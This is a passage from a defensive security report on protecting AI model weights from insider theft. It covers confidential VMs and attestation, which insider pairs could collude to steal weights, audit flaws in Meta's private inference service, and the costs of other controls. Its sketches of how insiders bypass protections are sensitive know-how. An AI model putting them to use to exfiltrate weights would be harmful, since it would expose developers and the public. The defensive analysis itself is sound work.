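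ANSSI is cautious partly because researchers have regularly circumvented these technologies in the ten years since they emerged. When ANSSI wrote, none of the platforms had been evaluated under Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products, and the scheme had no profile for this kind of remote execution. ANSSI also finds the technology very difficult to use securely, because the owner has to harden the guest against its host, attest all of the guest's software and make decryption depend on the result.

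The agency therefore says that confidential computing can't secure an entire system on its own, or meet the requirements in section 19.6 of SecNumCloud, its standard for cloud providers. It adds that users with highly sensitive data must also consider whether they can trust the whole hardware and software supply chain. It recommends the technology only where the expected security benefit exceeds the development cost.

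ANSSI still sees a net benefit in most cases. A CVM makes it harder for an administrator to read memory directly and for another tenant to exploit a side channel. It also helps against malware with high privileges and against cold-boot attacks, in which a thief reads memory chips soon after the power goes off.

A hostile administrator is still a threat on dedicated hardware, since ANSSI's definition includes a rogue employee. An owner's administrator can attempt the same attacks as a cloud provider's. But the owner, unlike a cloud customer, can control who enters the server room and who works alone there.

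The owner can also attest more of the software, because no cloud provider supplies the early start-up code. According to ANSSI, an organisation with its own physical servers can already verify every stage of a CVM's start-up, though it needs expert engineers to do so.

### Four jobs, alone and in pairs

How much a CVM adds for a developer depends on how the company divides the work around it. Suppose four people each hold one job:

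- The host administrator controls the hypervisor, BIOS, storage and network, and can copy the encrypted weights.
- The image builder writes, builds and signs the software that runs in the CVM.
- The policy officer decides which launch measurements, firmware versions, chips and debug settings the release service accepts. Before approving an image, this person reviews the source code and rebuilds the image from it.
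- The key custodian holds the weight key and runs the release service on a machine that the host administrator can't control. The service follows only policies that the policy officer has signed.

Suppose also that only the host administrator can get the encrypted file, no other readable copy exists, and nobody has a working attack on the processor.

| Acting alone | What the person can do | What stops a theft of the weights |
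|---|---|---|
| Host administrator | Stop the service, copy the encrypted file, start any image | The release service sends no key to an unapproved image |
| Image builder | Write code that leaks the weights | The policy officer's review |
| Policy officer | Approve debug mode, or lock out every server | No control over a server, and no encrypted file |
| Key custodian | Read the weight key, or refuse to release it | No encrypted file |

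Some pairs can get past these barriers:

| Acting together | Can they steal the weights? | How, or why not |
|---|---|---|
| Host administrator and policy officer | Yes | One approves debug mode and the other starts the CVM in that mode and reads its memory |
| Host administrator and key custodian | Yes | They decrypt the file on any computer |
| Image builder and policy officer | Yes, if the data can leave the network | They approve a leaking image, which the host administrator installs as a routine update |
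| Host administrator and image builder | Only if the review fails | The builder hides a weakness in the image and the administrator exploits it |
| Image builder and key custodian | No | They have the key but no encrypted file |
| Policy officer and key custodian | No | They have the key but no encrypted file |

On an ordinary server, the host administrator could steal the weights alone. In this example, no single person can, but three of the six possible pairs of people can. The CVM has created a two-person rule for reading the weights, meaning that it takes two authorised people to do it, and the hardware enforces part of that rule.

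A company can easily lose the rule's protection by letting everyone read its model store, because the key custodian can then steal the weights without help. Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept weaker protection for encrypted weights than for the TEE, but an owner shouldn't weaken that protection against people who can reach the key.

Signing can also give the builder too much power. Some designs let the CVM load any file with the builder's signature, so that updates don't need a new policy. The builder can then change those files without involving the policy officer, so a second person should have to approve each signature.

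The review also verifies nothing if the policy officer copies the expected hash from the builder's message. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which a second party compiles the same source code and gets an identical file. Where that isn't possible, the reviewer can use tools that compare the finished program with its source.

Old approvals are another weakness. If the policy still lists an image with a known bug, the host administrator can start that image, wait for the key to arrive and exploit the bug. The policy officer therefore has to withdraw an image's approval once a bug is found in it.

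Prompts need a separate safeguard because reading them doesn't require the weight key. If users' programs don't check the CVM's attestation, the host administrator can send their traffic to an ordinary server and read it there. Even if they do check it, the image builder and policy officer can together approve an altered image that reads prompts or changes answers.

#### When one team does everything

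At a small developer, the same six engineers may run the hosts, build the images, approve the measurements and hold the key that decrypts the model weights. Any of them can then copy the encrypted file and decrypt it on a laptop. The attestation reports would still be accurate, but they would not prevent this. The CVM would protect the weights only against people outside the team, such as another department using the same server or an intruder who has reached the hypervisor but none of the engineers' other accounts.

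A larger company can end up in the same position without noticing. If the release service runs as an ordinary virtual machine on the host administrator's cluster, the administrator can read the key from its memory. Someone who can reset every employee's password also effectively holds all four jobs.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until an inference server needs it, and logging every use. This suits a site whose servers request the key only at startup, because a second person can bring the service online for each planned restart. A stricter design runs the key service itself inside a TEE, so that the key never leaves it. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels for model weights effectively require this. At those levels, RAND also requires a TEE with protections against physical attacks, and the interposer research suggests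 that current SEV-SNP and TDX servers don't provide adequate ones.

Two teams are enough for the four jobs if one runs the hosts and builds the images while the other sets the policy and holds the key. The first team then can't get an unapproved image past the second, and the second team doesn't have the encrypted weights file. Each of the other two even splits gives one team a pair of jobs that is enough to steal the weights.

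### Running another company's model

When an organisation runs another company's model, their contract can divide these jobs. In NVIDIA's reference design for self-hosted proprietary models, the model provider controls the contents of the guest image, encrypts the weights and sets the policy for releasing the key. A key-release authority applies that policy. The customer's platform operator runs the physical servers, firmware, storage and network.

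The customer as a whole therefore acts only as the host administrator. Its chief executive can order staff to do anything to the servers but can't order the release of a key. A developer can't separate server administration from key release as firmly among its own employees, who report to the same managers and may cover for one another during holidays.

However, the provider faces a much stronger attacker. A rogue employee has to avoid colleagues and cameras, but a dishonest customer controls the facility's security and could take a server out of service for a month, replace the BIOS and fit an interposer. NVIDIA says its design doesn't protect against physical attacks or side channels. Restricting the key to approved chips wouldn't help against an attack like DDRop, because the customer has the approved chips in its server room.

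ANSSI's warning about a hostile administrator applies most strongly here. The design can stop a customer's employee from copying the model with ordinary tools, and a curious customer who is unwilling to attack the hardware. Against a customer determined to steal the model, the provider has to rely on its contract, inspections and choice of customers.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that the provider loses its assurance if anyone else controls the key service and only software policies protect it. But if the service is outside the facility, the customer may be unable to restart its servers when the connection fails. ANSSI warns that if the key provider and the operator are separate, a failure of either one's systems, or of the link between them, can stop everything. The provider could also withhold the key during a commercial dispute.

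The customer has secrets to protect too, because its prompts pass through software that the provider wrote. NVIDIA says its design doesn't stop an application from logging what users send. The customer's main defence is its control of the network, and it agrees with the provider in advance on permitted connections, logging rules and signed software. For sensitive work, NVIDIA suggests they may also want a source-code review or a reproducible build. NVIDIA's Kubernetes version of the design divides responsibility the same way and has the same limits.

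### What large operators have published

Meta, Google and Apple have each described an AI service that is supposed to keep the company's own staff away from users' data.

| Service | Processors at the company's own sites | SEV-SNP or TDX? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Private Processing | AMD processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs | SEV-SNP |
| Google's Private AI Compute | AMD processors and Google's own AI chips (TPUs) | SEV-SNP for work on the main processor; Google's own protections for the TPUs |
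| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple's own chips | Neither; TDX only in its extension to Google Cloud |

#### Meta

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last updated in October 2026, is the closest published match to the first case. It lists malicious or compromised insiders first among its attackers. Meta has disabled remote logins and console access to its production CVMs. Logs can leave a CVM only if they match approved patterns, which are part of the measured image, so an administrator can't quietly start recording prompts. Engineers diagnose faults through a restricted tool that limits how often they can use some functions. The language model's server keeps no persistent key-value cache.

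Meta requires several people to review each build and has outside companies monitor the result. Cloudflare keeps a log of approved software, and a user's phone won't connect to a CVM whose software isn't in the log. Meta employees who built and approved an image that leaked data would therefore leave a record outside the company. Approvals also expire, within weeks for the base image, and Meta publishes a list of withdrawn software every three hours.

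Some data still leaves the protected area. When a request needs current information, the model can send up to five search queries, of up to 100 characters each, in plaintext to Meta's ordinary systems. Users can see these queries and turn the feature off.

Outside auditors found serious mistakes before the service launched. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them high severity. The Trail of Bits (2025) review assumed that Meta insiders with physical access might mount persistent attacks. Several of the findings would have let an insider defeat the system without breaking the processor:

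- The CVM loaded configuration settings after the launch measurement. An insider could have used one to run malicious code that recorded every message, and the attestation would still have passed.
- The measurement left out the ACPI tables, the same gap that BadAML exploits. A malicious hypervisor could have used them to invent a device with access to the guest's private memory.
- The client believed the firmware version stated in the attestation report and didn't compare it with AMD's certificate. An attacker who had compromised old firmware could have claimed to be up to date.
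- The report contained no nonce, so anyone who broke into one CVM could have saved its report and keys and impersonated it indefinitely.

In the four-job example, the first two mistakes would have let the host administrator succeed alone. Trail of Bits says Meta fixed 16 issues fully and four partly before launch, and left eight minor ones unfixed, with a written justification. Meta added a nonce to every report, although Sardar's group later found that attackers could still relay the reports. Trail of Bits blames the implementation, not the TEE, and expects other organisations to repeat the same mistakes. An owner with a small security team will probably make some of them too, and few such owners will pay for a review this large.

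A second auditor, NCC Group (2025), found that Meta's enforceable guarantees rest mainly on SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential computing. The service is therefore exposed to new flaws like those researchers keep finding in AMD's processors. Meta says it will consider switching the service off if a flaw weakens its guarantees and no fix is available soon.

#### Google

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) claims protection against "any single or coordinated insider access". Google runs the service's CPU workloads in SEV-SNP virtual machines. The language models run on TPUs, which Google protects with its own hardware and a system that gives nobody command-line access. Google says staff can't reach user data even through the emergency accounts that companies often keep for serious faults.

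Google performs more of these roles itself than Meta does. Its servers check each other's attestations against Google's internal reference values, and an internal keystore gives a secret key to those that pass. Users' devices connect only to servers that can prove they have such a key. Google publishes hashes of the server programs and plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. Until then, outsiders have to trust that Google has separated the people who build the software from those who approve it.

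Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the outside audit, but it doesn't show how well SEV-SNP works in this system. NCC Group (2025) lists the SEV-SNP platform among the parts excluded from its review.

#### Apple

Apple originally built Private Cloud Compute entirely on its own chips, so the service provides little evidence about SEV-SNP or TDX in an owner's facility. Apple began using TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode when it extended the service to Google's data centres, which Google Cloud confirms. There, Apple is the outside party and depends on hardware that Google runs, much as a model provider depends on its customer's servers.

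Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company doesn't rely solely on confidential computing to stop attacks by people with privileged access outside the confidential VM. Apple counts the host's firmware and operating system as part of the trusted computing base and requires Google to run them without privileged access too. Apple also keeps an append-only, cryptographically verifiable ledger of every Google server in the service.

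Apple bases attestation on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for components that could leak user data if compromised. This is a sensible defense against attacks such as TEE.fail, because a key stolen from an Intel processor wouldn't be enough to forge both kinds of evidence. An owner who relies on AMD's or Intel's signature alone lacks this protection.

#### Users' data and model weights

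All three companies designed these services to protect users' data. Dividing duties is easier for that data than for a developer's own weights, because the user's phone belongs to someone outside the company and can refuse to send a message to the wrong server. With weights, the release service decides whether a server may receive them, and the developer's own employees run that service.

Meta and Google also send requests through outside relays so that an insider can't steer a chosen person's messages to a server they have tampered with. This helps protect an individual user's data, but it doesn't protect the model's weights. Every server that runs the model needs the weights, so someone trying to steal them can attack whichever server is convenient.

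### The theft of Google's AI secrets

In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*). According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), he took documents to build a startup in China.

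Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* reports that Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between May 2022 and April 2023, and that prosecutors said he uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. According to TechSpot, the documents described Google's TPU and GPU systems and the software that coordinates the chips.

A CVM on Google's inference servers would have made no difference, because Ding took documents that he could open through his job and did not need to read a server's memory. Limits on which documents each engineer could open, or an alert about large uploads to personal accounts, would have been more relevant.

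The case also weakens the argument that an owner can simply watch its staff. Ding copied files for almost a year and still worked at Google in December 2023, eight months after the copying ended. Most owners of inference servers have less security expertise than Google.

One conviction isn't enough to establish how insiders usually steal, and Ding's involved neither model weights nor a server administrator. A CVM would matter more against an administrator of inference servers who wanted the weights. But even then, an employee as patient as Ding would probably look first for a readable copy in the training storage.

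## How do its cost and benefit compare with physical and access controls?

The owner of a facility can also protect a model by limiting what administrators may do, recording what they do and locking up the servers. Most of these controls are older than confidential computing and work with any processor or GPU. Like a confidential virtual machine (CVM), each control stops some insiders, but others can bypass it.

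### Accounts and keys

With time-limited privileged access, administrators have no special rights until they request them and give a reason. The system then grants root access for perhaps two hours, and a gateway records the session. Someone who steals an off-duty administrator's password therefore gets an account with few rights. But an administrator with a legitimate task on the server can still get root access and copy data during the session. The recording helps only if other people keep and review it. The administrator may also know a route to the server that bypasses the gateway.

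Under the two-person rule, a sensitive command waits until a second authorised person approves it. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), a US research organisation, asks for two approvals on every update to sensitive code and warns that nobody should be able to bypass the rule, for example by forcing a change through or editing the files directly. An insider can still slip a harmful request past a busy colleague, or persuade the colleague to join in. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) repeats advice from the US standards body NIST to rotate approvers, which makes collusion harder. It also suggests splitting a key between custodians so that neither part works alone. A split key is stronger than an approval button because an administrator can't switch it off.

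Some owners remove interactive logins from inference hosts so that nobody can open a command line there. Staff change servers by sending new configurations through a deployment system, and they rebuild faulty servers instead of logging in to repair them. This takes away the easiest way to read memory, so an insider has to tamper with the deployment system or work from the hypervisor or firmware underneath.

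A hardware security module (HSM) is a device that stores keys and uses them internally without revealing them. It stops an insider from copying a master key and using it to decrypt a stolen weights file elsewhere. However, an ordinary inference server has to hold the decrypted weights in memory, where an administrator can read them. Someone with authority over the HSM can also use it to decrypt the file. According to ANSSI, no HSM available in October 2025 could check a confidential VM's attestation as part of its own access policy. An owner who wants to use an HSM with a confidential VM therefore has to run a separate release service between the two, and protect that service as well.

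### Outbound data

A large model takes time to steal over a slow connection. RAND suggests letting researchers run any code on the weights if the server returns no more than about 400 KB of output per hour. That is 3.5 GB per year, or 0.4% of an 810 GB model like the one in the first section.

A thief doesn't need the whole file, though. RAND says a copy with only four bits per weight may still work well, and it would take up about 200 GB instead of 810 GB. In some model designs, even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises owners to treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are. At 400 KB per hour, copying out 81 GB would still take 23 years.

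Production servers are a harder case because they must send out data. For its second-highest security level, RAND suggests that hardware should limit all output from a protected area to perhaps 5% of the size of the weights per year. For the 810 GB model, that is 1.3 KB per second, or about 320 tokens per second at four bytes per token. One server with eight B200s can produce several times as many. A busy service would need a higher limit, and an insider could then hide stolen data among the answers.

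Some of RAND's experts thought this control extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Both views can be right, because a strict limit suits a research server much better than a public service. The control also does little to protect prompts, since a confidential document may be only a few kilobytes long. An insider who can carry a drive out of the building avoids the limit.

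### The room, the hardware and the staff

Locked racks keep out people who have no reason to open a server. Cameras record the people who are let in, and a broken tamper seal shows that somebody has opened a case since the last check. A technician making a legitimate repair can still open the rack and break the seal. If the same technician also replaces the seal and writes the maintenance record, the seal and the record provide very little evidence of what was done to the server.

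RAND recommends at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints between any public area and the servers. It also suggests searching the premises for intruders about once an hour and for unauthorised devices about once a month. But a search of the room wouldn't find an interposer inside a closed server. Somebody has to open the machine and compare its memory slots, cards and cables with a record made when it arrived. These inspections need to be unpredictable, because an attacker who knows the schedule can remove the interposer beforehand.

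Staff vetting reduces the chance that a dishonest person gets privileged access. RAND calls for background checks on all employees and extensive screening every six months for those who can access the weights. Vetting doesn't help much against an honest employee whose circumstances change between checks, or one whose account an outsider has stolen. RAND cites a US Department of Defense finding that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, others had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This supports training staff to report concerns, but also suggests that many thieves give no obvious warning.

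### Which attackers each control stops

The table considers the theft of weights from a server that stores them encrypted and decrypts them to run the model. It treats each control as the only one in place and assumes that it works as intended. The five attackers are:

- an administrator who uses only software;
- an administrator who opens the server and attaches or removes hardware;
- two host administrators, one of whom approves the other's work;
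- an outsider who has stolen one administrator's account;
- a person who controls the key or its release policy and can also reach the encrypted file.

"Detected" means that the control doesn't block the theft but leaves evidence for somebody else to find.

| Control | Software-only administrator | Administrator with rack access | Two colluding insiders | Stolen account | Key or policy holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
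| Time-limited access with recording | Detected | Unaffected | Detected | Made harder | Detected |
| Two-person rule for commands, keys and rack visits | Made harder | Made harder | Unaffected | Made harder | Prevented |
| No interactive logins | Made harder | Unaffected | Made harder | Made harder | Unaffected |
| Keys in an HSM | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Made harder |
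| Limits on outbound data | Made harder | Unaffected | Made harder | Made harder | Made harder |
| Locked racks, cameras and seals | Unaffected | Detected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Hardware inspection | Unaffected | Detected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Staff vetting | Made harder | Made harder | Made harder | Unaffected | Made harder |
| Confidential computing with attestation | Prevented if patched | Made harder | Prevented if patched | Prevented if patched | Unaffected |

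These ratings are judgements, and some are open to dispute. ANSSI would probably object to "prevented if patched", given its verdict on hostile administrators. The rating holds if the administrator has only published techniques and the server has every fix installed. If the administrator has found a new flaw, or attacks before a fix is available, "made harder" would be more accurate.

The rating for two colluding insiders depends on their roles. A CVM excludes the host's software no matter how many administrators control it, so two administrators can do no more than one. But a CVM wouldn't stop a pair that included the policy officer from the earlier four-job example.

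The two-person rule has the opposite strengths. It is rated "prevented" against a key holder because one custodian cannot use a split key alone. For commands the rating is only "made harder", because the approver may not understand the request and there may be a way around the rule. The same applies at the rack, where a second person who doesn't know what an interposer looks like could watch a colleague install one without recognizing it.

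The HSM's rating is low because the table covers theft of the weights, not of the key. An HSM would be much more useful combined with a CVM, because the server's memory would no longer be an easier place to steal the weights from.

For vetting, "made harder" means only that the attacker is less likely to be on the staff, because vetting creates no technical obstacle.

### Costs other than speed

Confidential computing restricts which hardware an owner can buy. The main processor is a small part of the expense. Chrapek and colleagues give prices of $2,130 and $10,710 for the two Intel models they used, and a GPU server costs far more than either. Owners whose GPUs have no confidential mode face a larger expense, because replacing working A100s could cost more than everything else in the project.

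Attestation takes skilled engineering. ANSSI says users must currently either build their own error-prone systems or rely on third-party products they can't properly check. Standard guest images may also lack protections against attacks from the host, and enabling them takes expert knowledge. Published prices for this work are scarce, but the long outside audits of Meta's and Google's services give some idea of its scale.

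Faults take longer to diagnose because confidential mode turns off the GPU's performance counters and the host can no longer inspect a guest's memory after a crash. The host also can't scan that memory for malware. ANSSI says that users who keep the provider's privileged software out of the guest may lose the remote console and automatic configuration at first start-up. In an owner's facility, the platform team would have to find other ways to do those jobs.

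Owners also depend on the chipmakers for security fixes. RAND's level for insider threats requires production systems to install critical updates, including firmware and microcode, within seven days. Owners could not have fully fixed Mior within seven days of its publication, because part of AMD's fix wasn't due until the following month. Each update requires a restart and a new attestation, and the expected values in the release policy may have to change.

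Owners also lose some features, such as direct transfers from network cards to GPUs. They have to give up live migration too if they want to rule out flaws like the one in TDX. Chrapek and colleagues found that the TDX drivers lacked working support for NUMA, the feature that keeps a program's data in the memory nearest to its processor. This slowed models that ran across two processors.

Physical and access controls also have drawbacks. Two-person approval delays urgent repairs at night, and recordings take time to review. If staff can't log in to a server, they need good automation, which a small team may not have. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would seriously harm productivity, collaboration and company culture.

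### A budget for 20 servers

RAND gives no prices for its recommendations, so the following budget depends on assumptions that an owner should replace with its own figures. Suppose an organisation runs 20 servers with eight GPUs each at one site, and its busiest load uses all of them. The assumptions are:

- A server costs $400,000 and lasts four years. Power, space and maintenance add $40,000 per year, for a total of $140,000 per year.
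- Attestation, guest images and firmware policy take up two engineers, who cost $250,000 each per year.
- A guard or technician costs $100,000 per year and works 1,800 hours.
- Locks, cameras, seals and inspections for the racks cost $30,000 per year.
- Staff open the racks 200 times per year for three hours at a time.

Keeping two people on site at all times takes 17,520 hours of work per year, which requires ten employees if each works 1,800 hours. The number of extra servers is calculated from the formula for lost throughput and rounded up to whole machines.

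| Item | Calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lost capacity at 3% | 1 extra server | $140,000 |
| Lost capacity at 15% | 4 extra servers | $560,000 |
| Lost capacity at 39% | 13 extra servers | $1,820,000 |
| Attestation engineering | 2 engineers | $500,000 |
| Two people on site at all times | 10 employees | $1,000,000 |
| A second person for rack visits only | 600 hours at about $56 | $33,000 |
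| Rack security | Assumed | $30,000 |

At a 3% loss, confidential computing costs $640,000, including the extra server and the engineers, compared with $1,030,000 for continuous two-person cover and rack security. It stays cheaper up to a 13% loss, the most that three extra servers can make up. At a 39% loss, it costs more than twice as much as the physical controls. Software changes that reduce the loss are therefore worth making before buying more servers.

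The result depends most on the assumption of continuous cover. If a second person attends only when somebody opens a rack, physical security costs $63,000 per year instead of $1,030,000. Confidential computing then costs more even with no throughput loss, because of the cost of the engineers. Many data centres also have guards already, so the owner would pay only for additional staff.

The comparison also depends on fleet size, because continuous cover costs about the same for 20 servers as for 200 in the same building, while lost capacity grows with the fleet. At 200 servers, a 3% loss requires seven more machines, which cost $980,000 per year, nearly as much as the ten employees. At two servers, the pair of engineers would cost more than the hardware they protect, so a site that small needs a ready-made product and has to trust it.

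Guards at the rack don't stop an administrator from copying the weights through software, and a CVM doesn't stop someone from attaching an interposer. At a 3% loss, confidential computing, rack security and a second person for each visit would together cost the organisation $703,000. This combination addresses both kinds of attack and costs less than continuous cover alone.

These sums are small compared with the cost of the security team that RAND recommends. For the level that covers insiders, it recommends at least 24 people, or 5% of the organisation's staff if that is larger. At $250,000 each, 24 people would cost $6 million per year. For the next level, RAND recommends about 100 people.

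### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers a system should be able to stop. RAND based them partly on interviews with 32 experts, two of whom specialised in insider threats, so the levels reflect informed opinion more than measured results. RAND describes them as a guide for security teams, not a formal standard.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures most relevant to insiders | Independent layers of defence |
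|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, access logs, multifactor authentication | None specified |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, managed keys, guarded data centres | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Few copies, restricted interfaces, two approvals, insider threat programme | Two |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output, no phones or laptops near the weights | Four |
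| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone | Eight |

SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. At SL3, even authorised users can't read the weights directly. They have to use an interface that makes copying difficult, or work on an isolated network that no storage device can leave. RAND also suggests limits of 100 people with output-limited access, 50 with direct access on an isolated network, and 20 who can make copies. Some of its experts wanted to cut the total to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible.

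Confidential computing first appears at SL4, so RAND seems to believe that an owner can deal with insiders without it. But the SL3 rule against direct reading is hard to enforce against root users on an ordinary inference server. An organisation with no plans to reach SL4 could still use a CVM to enforce the rule on the people who run the host.

RAND's conditions for confidential computing include protection against physical attacks, but current SEV-SNP and TDX servers don't protect against them adequately. Turning on confidential mode is therefore not enough to meet RAND's SL4 requirement for confidential computing, let alone to reach SL4 as a whole.

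#### The recommended order

RAND generally advises putting mature versions of one level's controls in place before spending heavily on the next. Its summary lists eight urgent priorities for leading AI developers, unranked but in a sensible order. The first three are a security plan that covers theft of the weights, keeping all copies on a few monitored systems, and reducing the number of people with access. The next four are restricted interfaces, an insider threat programme, several layers of defence, and outside testing. Confidential computing is last, and RAND notes that it is harder to implement than the others but has strong support in the industry.

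That support was one of two points on which RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed. At the time, confidential computing for GPUs was not ready for production. Meta now runs it in a service for WhatsApp users, so lack of readiness is no longer a reason to wait. However, the interposer attacks of 2025 and 2026 have shown that RAND was right to ask for physical protection as well.

RAND's later guidance, *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, is less careful on this point. It lists AMD's SEV and Intel's TDX among its off-the-shelf options and repeats a vendor's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". ANSSI's paper and the interposer research contradict that claim.

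#### Proposals for the highest level

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, is trying to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the group's first draft standard, which assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. The draft's acknowledgments include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI who contributed, but this doesn't mean that either company has adopted it.

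The draft starts with the measures that take longest to arrange, such as buildings, hardware and staff programmes. Weights stay in isolated areas where nobody can write code interactively. Physical limits on bandwidth prevent large network transfers, so large amounts of data must travel on encrypted drives. Staff enter the secure zone through double doors designed to stop anyone from following an authorised person in, and two authorised people must be present at all times. According to the draft, dual approval is especially important because private companies can't vet their staff as thoroughly as a government can.

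Thiergart and colleagues want more from confidential computing than current products provide. They object that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs rely on a TEE in the main processor to isolate memory and check code. In their design, the accelerator protects itself and decrypts the weights internally, so a flaw in SEV-SNP or TDX wouldn't expose the weights. They urge developers to approach chipmakers early because such features take years to design.

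*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that private companies can't reach SL5 without government help, because each additional layer costs a company much more while many of the benefits, such as lower national security risks, go to society as a whole. The budget for 20 servers also leaves out these wider benefits. It counts what the owner spends on protection but not the harm to other people if somebody steals the model.

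An insider can also take more than the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate set of five levels for the techniques and know-how behind a model, and identifies 44 ways to steal them. This knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and a short conversation may reveal some of it. A CVM on an inference server does almost nothing to protect it.

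### Where confidential computing replaces other controls

A CVM can replace much of the two-person approval needed on the host. Without one, any root command on an inference server could expose the weights, so a cautious owner would want a second person to approve every command. With a patched and attested CVM, routine maintenance no longer exposes the weights, and the owner can reserve two-person approval for a few actions, such as changing the release policy, signing an image or opening a server.

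The owner may also be able to vet host administrators less intensively than the people who control keys and images. Session recording remains useful for investigating sabotage, but the owner no longer has to rely on it to catch someone copying weights from memory. The owner should not relax these controls while a server has a known, unfixed flaw, and should bring back two-person approval for host commands or move the model to another machine until the flaw is fixed.

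Confidential computing needs other controls wherever the table rates it below "prevented": locked racks and inspections against interposers, and a split key or second approver against misuse by the policy holder. The table omits two weaknesses because they involve people and software inside the CVM. A root user in the guest can read the weights, so the image should allow no interactive logins. Approved software could also leak data, and limits on outbound data help in that case.

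### What to adopt first

A small site with a few servers and one team of engineers should start with the cheapest controls. The team should find every copy of the weights, delete those it doesn't need, and keep the rest on as few systems as possible. It should then give fewer people permanent root access and require hardware security keys for logins. Locks, cameras and a second person for rack visits add little to the cost. Limiting outbound traffic also makes sense, even if the limit has to be high.

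The next step is to give the release policy and half of the key to someone outside the team, perhaps in another department. Until that happens, a CVM adds little protection against the engineers. After that, confidential computing is worth adding if the existing hardware supports it and a maintained product handles attestation. The order changes if the site runs another company's model, because the model's owner already controls the key and will probably insist on a CVM from the start.

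Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, need all of these controls at once. Their models attract organised attackers who may recruit more than one employee, and they have many host administrators. Confidential computing comes out ahead in the table for this situation because two colluding administrators can defeat an approval rule but not a patched CVM. Frontier developers can also spread the cost of the engineers over thousands of GPUs.

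The company should still secure its training storage and cut the number of readable copies before relying on a CVM, but it can start work on attestation at the same time. RAND makes this exception to its usual order for organisations that have to reach several security levels within a few years, because some of the more advanced measures take so long to prepare. The early work should include hardware purchases, since a server bought this year without a supported GPU or Intel's cryptographic integrity could still be running the company's models in four years.
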